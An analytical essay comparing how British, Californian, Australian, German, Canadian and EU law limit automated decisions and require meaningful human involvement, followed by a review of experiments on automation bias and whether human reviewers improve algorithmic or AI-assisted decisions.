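In Britain and under California's privacy rules, the requirements for automated decisions apply to an employer only if no person was really involved in the decision. Even then, the employer may usually automate the decision, but it has to tell people about the software and give them certain rights.

### What Britain changed

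The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with four articles, 22A to 22D. Ministers could make regulations under these articles from 19 June 2025. The articles took full effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

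Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The larger change is that Britain now generally permits such decisions. Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". If the Munich bank were in Manchester and used no sensitive data, it could let software alone refuse the loan without showing that automation was necessary or that the customer had agreed to it. Under Article 22C, the bank would still have to give her information about the decision and let her state her view, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

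The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that, except for decisions using sensitive data, the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. That is a fair description. The bill's safeguards are close to those the GDPR already required for automated decisions under its contract and consent exceptions, so people gained little in return for losing the general ban.

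Article 22B keeps the ban for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies if the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is a substantial public interest. Separately, controllers may not automate a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which they do not have to weigh the effect on the person.

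Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Parliament has to approve the regulations. They could, for example, state whether a review lasting a few seconds is enough. No minister appears to have used this power yet.

The Act also introduced similar rules for the police, which appear in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). These usefully add that when the police reconsider an automated decision, they must ask how far the new conclusion relies on profiling. An officer who runs the same profile again and repeats the result would struggle to pass that test. Article 22C does not require this of private companies.

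### The British regulator's draft test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects meaningful involvement to include a person assessing the decision at a point where this has an "actual impact on the outcome". The person should have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should also consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

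A person has to be involved in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

The ICO draft's example of real involvement is fairly undemanding. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example does not mention the manager asking the employee why he was late.

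The draft also excludes some automatic refusals. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and the software only applies it, the draft treats the person as having made the decision. By that reasoning, software that rejects every applicant without a driving licence may not be making a decision, while software that predicts who will be a good driver is. The distinction makes sense for identifying who exercised judgment, but it does little for an applicant who had a good reason for not yet having a licence.

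The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* treats a review after the decision as human intervention, a safeguard for automated decisions. Such a review does not count as human involvement in the decision.

The ICO's updated guidance is not yet final, and the previous version remains available until the update is finished, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The previous version, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, uses a simpler test: whether someone with the power to change the decision looks at it before it takes effect. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. On 13 November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the updated guidance as forthcoming.

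Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The code should carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account where relevant, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. It will draw on a call for evidence about AI agents that closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists automated decisions among the call's six themes.

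### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the agency's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

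The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase sounds as though it might include software that does most of the work, but it has a narrower meaning. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), it means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the human reviewer must:

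- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The November 2024 proposal would have covered much more. It included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, according to SHRM's *What Is ADMT?*, which might have included a score that a manager considers alongside other factors. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It also deleted the references to AI, though it maintains that the rules still apply to AI that processes personal information.

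California's rules define significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, health care, or work and pay, according to PYMNTS. They cover independent contractors, unlike Colorado's. Public bodies and many nonprofits fall outside California's rules, but the British articles apply to them too.

A business that uses ADMT for such a decision must first give people a notice explaining the purpose of the software, how it processes personal information and what happens if they opt out. People can ask how the business used the software on them, and they can generally opt out. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a phone number, according to the National Law Review.

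A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Under this human appeal exception, people can appeal a decision after software has made it but cannot opt out beforehand. A separate exception for hiring applies if the business uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that qualifies does not have to offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal under these rules.

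### Twenty seconds per applicant

Suppose a large company advertises the same job in Manchester and Los Angeles and receives 900 applications in each city. Its software predicts how well each applicant would perform and ranks them. A recruiter spends 20 seconds on each application, or five hours per city. In each city, she invites 50 people to interview and rejects the other 850.

If she sees only names and ranks, her work fails Britain's test because she has not taken the relevant data into account, and California's because she has reviewed only the output.

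The tests diverge if she does slightly more. Suppose she has been trained on the software, is allowed to reject the top-ranked applicant, and glances through each one-page CV next to its rank. If the CV is the only other relevant information, the Los Angeles company has a decent argument that she meets all three conditions. The definition sets no minimum time and doesn't require her work to make any difference, though one could object that nobody "analyses" a CV in 20 seconds.

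In Manchester the company is in a weaker position, because "meaningful" is an open standard and the regulator's criteria are not exhaustive. A ranking by predicted performance is profiling, so the company must consider how much the result depended on the ranking. If the 50 people she invited are exactly the top 50, the company will find it hard to show that she actually affected the result. She may have had good reasons to agree with the ranking, but she would need some evidence of them. The ICO had already warned that decisions can become solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

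California's test is also stricter about what the reviewer must consider. Suppose applicants also submit a two-page cover letter, which the software ignores, and one letter explains a three-year gap in employment. The British draft refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which arguably excludes a letter that played no part in it. California requires the reviewer to consider any other relevant information. The letter is relevant, and the recruiter can't have read it properly in 20 seconds, so on a literal reading the Los Angeles rejection is automated.

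Colorado's adopted rules treat whether the reviewer had enough time as evidence in itself, while in Britain and California the time matters only as a sign of the review's quality.

The two laws differ more in the rights they give applicants after a solely automated rejection than in their tests for human involvement. A rejected applicant in Manchester can insist that a person review her application. In Los Angeles, the company has to give notice and answer requests for information, but an applicant may never get a human decision if the hiring exception applies.

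Using sensitive data can make the Manchester rejection unlawful. If the CV mentions that the applicant chaired a union branch and the software uses that fact, the company must meet one of the exceptions in Article 22B.

### Do these tests reward a token human?

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that the British Act gives firms an incentive to add a person to the process, because doing so may release them from the safeguards. The person might contribute very little. Adding one could also deprive the applicant of an explanation, because the Act limited the right to information about the software's logic to decisions that need the safeguards.

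Some evidence suggests that employers already overestimate how much their staff contribute to decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of them had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across Britain, but the findings suggest that a company can sincerely believe its recruiter makes the decisions even when the recruiter's involvement is only token.

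Token human review does not satisfy either the British or the Californian test, so a firm that wants to avoid the duties on automated decisions has a reason to pay for real review. According to the National Law Review, businesses can avoid the burden of compliance with California's rules only if they train their reviewers and have them actively examine the output and other relevant information.

If a proper look at an application takes three minutes, the Manchester recruiter needs 45 hours for all 900. The company could instead admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. If 4% of the 850 rejected applicants then ask for human intervention, and each case takes 15 minutes, the 34 cases would take eight and a half hours, plus the time needed to inform people. On these figures, a company that wants to comply with the least staff time would automate openly. The British Act therefore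 seems to give employers less reason than the old ban did to have people properly review applications, except where they use sensitive data.

It also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person makes the decisions. The 20-second reviews take five hours in total, only three and a half hours less than openly automating the decisions. But the company also avoids notices, explanations and disputes, which may be its main aim.

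The reply also depends on somebody noticing when the human is a token. A company judges for itself whether its recruiter was meaningfully involved, and if it concludes that she was, it does not have to tell applicants about these rights. A rejected applicant in Britain can still request her personal data, which may include her rank, but she first has to suspect that she was ranked. Colorado's presumption handles this better, because the employer has to produce evidence about its reviewer when the software has ranked someone.

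Sargeant and colleagues recommend that firms record whether the reviewer agreed with the software, and why or why not. Most companies would think to ask for reasons only when an employee overrides the software, but asking either way removes the temptation to agree just to save typing. A recruiter could still paste the same sentence 850 times, but a regulator could spot that in minutes. Sargeant and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which kinds of records improve decisions.

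They also consider software that shows a warning when a prediction is uncertain. The warnings could help the recruiter decide which applicants need ten minutes and which need only 20 seconds. But decisions about unflagged applicants would still need her meaningful involvement, and the warnings would not make her review any more meaningful if she followed the ranking every time anyway. Predictions also tend to be less certain for groups with little data, so members of those groups could face more doubt and delay.

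That last problem can give an applicant a claim even if the company's human involvement is enough to avoid the safeguards. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a practice that puts people of a particular race, sex or other protected group at a disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This applies whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

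## Official discretion: Australian, German and Canadian limits on automated government decisions

The British and Californian tests measure how much a person contributed to a decision. Most statutes that give powers to officials are older than those tests, and if they reserve decisions to humans, they usually do so by implication. They provide that a minister "may" grant a visa, or that a commissioner must be "satisfied" of something. In Australia, an appeal court has treated human thought as an element of a decision, while Parliament has passed dozens of provisions that let a computer decide in an official's place.

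### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. Celantano wrote in his note that he wanted the tax paid while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked him to put it in writing for the bank.

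Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced the letter and sent it without his reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. In May the office told him that he still owed about A$345,000 in interest, and a year later it waived only part of that interest.

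In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already waived the interest and could not replace that waiver with a less generous one. Two of the three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, rejected this. They agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle everything, but held that a decision to waive interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive that much.

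Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the usual picture of a decision as someone thinking and then acting "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest and had caused the letter to go out. If he had dictated a letter and then signed a mistyped version without checking it, people would still say that he had made a decision. Kerr also pointed out that the bank had lent money relying on the letter.

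The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

*Pintarich* does not establish a general rule that machines cannot make decisions. No software weighed his request. A template added a sentence that nobody had chosen, and the majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Their reasoning does not stop agencies from sending automated letters, but it means that some of those letters have no legal force, and here the person who relied on the letter bore the cost. The same reasoning could help citizens in other cases, since someone who receives an automated demand could argue that nobody decided she owed the money.

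The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that, and his doubt seems justified now that AI agents can write a new letter for each case. An agent could tell a taxpayer that her interest is waived, using wording that no official has seen, even in a template.

### Laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliament can remove the problem by legislating. Section 495A of the Migration Act, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and exercise powers under designated parts of migration law. The programs operate "under the Minister's control", and the law treats their decisions as the minister's own. The Department of Immigration and Citizenship relied on this section when a senator asked about the authority for SkillSelect,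 the online system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas (*Question Taken on Notice*, 2012).

Such a provision treats the automated output as the minister's decision, whether or not anyone went through a mental process to reach it. The applicant gets a decision she can enforce or challenge, and the minister is responsible for it, but the provision does not require anyone to consider her case.

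The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some with none. Government drafters now assume that a system needs express authority from Parliament before making a decision under a statute. They also expect the law to name a natural person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The note separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating the second kind.

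Parliamentary committees worry most about fettering. An official with discretion must consider each case on its merits and may not bind herself in advance to a fixed rule. A program that applies the same criteria to everyone may fetter that discretion, as one committee warned when it asked the government to explain its plans to automate migration and biosecurity decisions (iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*).

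### Reform since Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that claimed debts from welfare recipients, largely by averaging their annual income across fortnights. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in July 2023 and recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

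The framework still does not exist. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). The government is unlikely to support it.

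Parliament has gone further for one large programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The scheme's agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. On 19 August 2026 Parliament passed amendments (NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026)) that let the agency's chief executive arrange for computers to take administrative action, which expressly includes exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind.

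According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), before a computer can make a decision that involves judgment, the chief executive must make a written instrument listing circumstances in which the judgment must always go a particular way. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. For instance, the computer might approve a claim for assistive technology if the item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. A human must decide any case that does not match the listed circumstances.

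Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the University of Technology Sydney had objected to these provisions in May. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) they wrote that, as far as they knew, no Australian law had ever expressly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions. They wanted this banned except for decisions clearly in the person's favour, much as California lets software approve care but not refuse it.

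The Act lets the chief executive replace part of a discretion with fixed rules, which would probably be unlawful fettering without the statute's permission. "Automating discretion" seems the wrong name for this, because a rule that must always produce the same answer leaves no discretion to exercise. The risk is to people who match a listed circumstance but have an unusual reason for different treatment. The department expects computers to reject claims that exceed a participant's funding limit, and humans to decide whether to pay more because the participant was a victim of fraud. If a dishonest provider has emptied a woman's budget and she then claims for a wheelchair repair, the program correctly applies its rule and rejects the claim. A human considers the fraud only if the woman or something in the process brings it to the agency's attention.

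Correcting errors may also be slow. The chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one, but Brennan and colleagues noted that the bill did not let staff use this power. If computers decided 300,000 claims a day and got one in a thousand wrong, the chief executive would have 300 decisions to correct each day. Participants keep their ordinary rights of review, but they have to seek review themselves. The House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026)). This gives advocates a little time to spot a bad rule.

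Two other Australian systems show how discretion can disappear without any such law. Since July 2024, human assessors have used a tool to set funding for aged care, and they must accept its result. In 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but the software kept cancelling them as before.

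### Germany: a law, and no discretion

Germany limits automated decisions in its general code for public authorities, the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 35a, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a binding ruling in an individual case entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

German law distinguishes discretion (*Ermessen*) from a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion when the conditions for acting are met and it can still choose what to do. The word "may" usually signals discretion. An authority has a margin of judgment when it makes the final decision on whether a vague condition is met. Examiners have such a margin when they grade an oral exam, because a court will not grade it again.

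The second idea covers less than an outsider might expect. German courts review in full whether a trader is "reliable" enough to stay in business, so the authority has no margin of judgment, even though the question plainly calls for evaluation and in Australia would be grouped with "fit and proper person". On the wording of section 35a, a legislature could therefore let a machine rule that a trader is unreliable, provided that the authority had no choice about what followed. Many difficult decisions fall outside the section's protection because officials don't have the final say on them.

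It also does not bind the legislature, which can pass a more specific law with different conditions. The tax code lets tax offices issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and the social security code has a similar rule. Neither repeats the express exclusion of discretion. Under the tax code, however, a taxpayer can have an official look at her return before the decision, without having to appeal, by entering something in a designated free-text field.

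Section 35a applies only to fully automated rulings. It does not cover a ruling that an official issues after reading a program's recommendation, and it does not specify how much the official must do. A German authority could therefore evade it by giving an official a token role, just as a bank could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Canada: the higher the stakes, the more human the decision

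Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, bases its limits much more on a decision's consequences than on the kind of judgment involved. Before a department uses a system, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and people can usually recover from them, the system may decide without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at level III, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, and at level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

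The German and Canadian rules can give opposite results. If an office may waive a C$50 fee on compassionate grounds, section 35a would rule out full automation because the decision is discretionary, while the Canadian directive would probably allow it because so little is at stake. If a disability pension must end when a recipient's income passes a fixed amount, Germany could automate the decision by statute because it requires only arithmetic. In Canada, losing a pension might well reach level III, and a human would then have to make the final decision even though the rule leaves no room for judgment.

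She could still help, for example by noticing that the income belongs to someone else with the same name. The Canadian approach makes more sense if human involvement is meant to catch serious errors, and the German approach if it is meant to ensure that a person exercises judgment where the law calls for it.

The Canadian levels depend on a score that departments can lower. In the Treasury Board's questionnaire, level III begins above 50% of the maximum impact score and level IV above 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the marks available for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system that scores 55% could therefore drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. Testing and consultation may well make errors rarer, but they do not affect whether a refusal can be reversed.

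The directive is also government policy, not legislation passed by Parliament. Departments have to follow it, but a person challenging the loss of a benefit would normally need to show that the decision was unfair or unreasonable under ordinary administrative law. That person could cite the directive as evidence of what the government considers proper.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a more specific requirement for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checking that a traveller matches the photo in her own passport, because that is not remote identification.

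The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026 with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this kind. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and the rule now applies from 2 December 2027.

It is important that the two people check each match separately. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms one in ten. One checker would let 100 through, while two who make unrelated mistakes would let through about ten. If the second sees that the first has clicked "confirm" and simply agrees, 100 would still get through. Even people who work apart will make some of the same mistakes, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both. But they can compare the faces themselves, so they have a better chance of catching errors than Uber's two reviewers had if all they saw was a fraud signal.

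A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. In these fields, EU or national lawmakers can drop the second check if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

### Judges and arbitrators

Courts have begun to infer similar limits for themselves. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for therapy for a child with autism. He asked ChatGPT about the case and included its answers in his judgment, which favoured the child.

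Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. No Colombian statute reserved judging for humans. The Court relied on the right to due process, which includes the right to a proper judge, and held that AI may not replace human reasoning in deciding a case. It let the judgment stand because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. It also required judges who use such tools to disclose this, check the output and protect personal data. The Court ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council issued in December 2024.

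The order of events mattered to the Court for much the same reason that a mental process mattered in *Pintarich*. The judge had reached his own conclusion before the machine produced its text. This distinction is sensible, but outsiders can rarely check it, because even if chat logs show when a judge asked a question, only the judge knows whether he had already made up his mind.

An American dispute raises the issue for arbitrators, the private judges whom parties appoint by agreement. In April 2025 John LaPaglia, who had lost a consumer arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI and so exceeded his powers. His evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article, the award came quickly, and LaPaglia said it contained facts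 nobody had presented. His lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written and got a yes, but that answer is very weak evidence.

If the allegation were proved, the argument would be stronger than most arguments for an implied reservation, because the parties had agreed on a human arbitrator. They could have agreed on something else. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administered LaPaglia's case, has offered an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing its draft award. The case would be harder if the arbitrator had reached his own conclusion and had software write the reasons. LaPaglia's complaint about invented facts would still matter, because a person who checked the draft should have caught them.

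### Does naming an official exclude a machine?

The argument for an implied reservation is that the statute gives the power to an official, and a machine is not that official, so a machine may not use it.

As it stands, the argument is too broad, because it would also prevent the official's staff from making decisions. In 1943 the English Court of Appeal held in the *Carltona* case that civil servants may generally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, since no minister could attend to every decision personally. Australian statutes often expressly allow delegation. In *Pintarich*, the Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to waive interest to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. A law that names an official therefore usually doesn't require that person to consider every case.

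The usual rules of delegation allow officials to pass powers to people, so the fact that a tax officer in Hobart may decide for the Commissioner does not mean a program may too. The NDIS amendments treat the two differently. They let the scheme's regulator delegate the power to ban unsafe providers to staff at a set grade, "Executive Level 2" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026)). Parliament wrote a separate division for computers, with its own conditions.

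The 46 computer provisions are also good evidence that officials cannot hand decisions to software without specific legal authority, because Parliament would hardly have needed them otherwise. The evidence is not conclusive, since legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt.

A better argument for automation is that the official decides once, by approving the rules, and the program is only a tool for applying them. That argument works well where the law leaves nothing to weigh, but it fails where the official has discretion, because the rule against fettering forbids deciding every case in advance. The New South Wales Ombudsman, whom Brennan and colleagues quote, concluded that a system is unlawful if officials no longer exercise "genuine discretion" that a statute gave them.

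AI agents only partly weaken that objection. Brennan and colleagues doubt that any AI system, however sophisticated, can assess individual circumstances with much nuance. That was a fair description of decision trees but is much less convincing for current agents, which can read a whole file and respond to an unusual letter in it. Such an agent might fetter a discretion less than a tired official who follows the manual. But it would still lack authority, because the official to whom Parliament gave the power would not have considered the case. The NDIS amendments would not authorise it either, because they let computers make these judgments only where fixed circumstances lead to a fixed result, and the agent would weigh each case on its merits.

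The wording of the power therefore matters more than the official's title. The interest law in *Pintarich* shows that one statute can contain several kinds of task. Calculating the interest is arithmetic. To waive it, the Commissioner had to be "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances made a waiver "fair and reasonable", and even then the law provided only that he "may" waive it. Software could calculate the charge, collect the evidence about Pintarich's divorce and draft a letter for either outcome. The waiver wording strongly implies that a human must decide. That inference is weak for the calculation, although Australian drafters would want express authority to automate it too if it amounted to a decision.

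## What experiments show about human reviewers

All of these laws rest on the assumption that a person with enough authority, time and information will correct the software when it is wrong. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence for this assumption, and he argues that most of the research contradicts it.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency that would not let an unreliable program decide by itself may buy it anyway once the rules say that an employee can override it. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns that risk scores contain errors and biases, but it let courts use them because judges keep their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason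 to have one that judges may use only when it makes no difference.

Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their reviewers improve decisions, and to get public approval, before they use a system. Researchers have since run many more experiments, some with language models giving the advice.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, as when an insurer's physician signs an unjustified refusal that the software recommended. She may also miss a problem that the software did not point out, as when she never looks for a letter that the software's summary left out.

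Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The drop may be a different size in hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a real product with so many errors might not stay in use for long.

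A language model's errors can mislead even doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73%, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without access to AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

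Reviewers also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found both problems among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task.

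One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" program that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Professionals who decided without a program favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair program, and those who used the discriminatory program discriminated against women. But even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They overrode it partly to favour applicants of their own nationality, German or Italian.

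The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. One reason for caution is that participants were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the generic program predicted performance better than the fair one. But employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

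*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines real bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the paper's abstract.

Some of the evidence on automation bias is weaker than it looks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that several studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and were trying to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much less automation bias, or none. But the radiologists and the Pakistani physicians were also experts, so expertise protects against automation bias only partly, at best.

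### Do people and AI together do better than AI alone?

A reviewer can make mistakes and still be worth having. To judge a reviewer's value, researchers need to compare decisions made by the person alone, the software alone, and the two together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that studies with different performance measures can be compared. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many of these laws require.

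When people outperformed the software, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the software outperformed people, the combination did worse than the software alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the software identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the software scored 73%, people 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software.

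The average loss varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments published in 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction when analysed separately. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger, later analysis limited to generative AI, found a loss again. It used AI agents to search for studies and extract the data, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

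In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a sourced answer from CORA, a language model connected to medical literature. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

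That is a large improvement, but CORA's own answers were right about 87% of the time, judging by the study's counts. The physicians adopted its correct advice in only 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA was wrong. The study used a fairly weak model for this part. On a larger set of questions, CORA running on GPT-5 answered 93% correctly, which would leave reviewers with fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly override.

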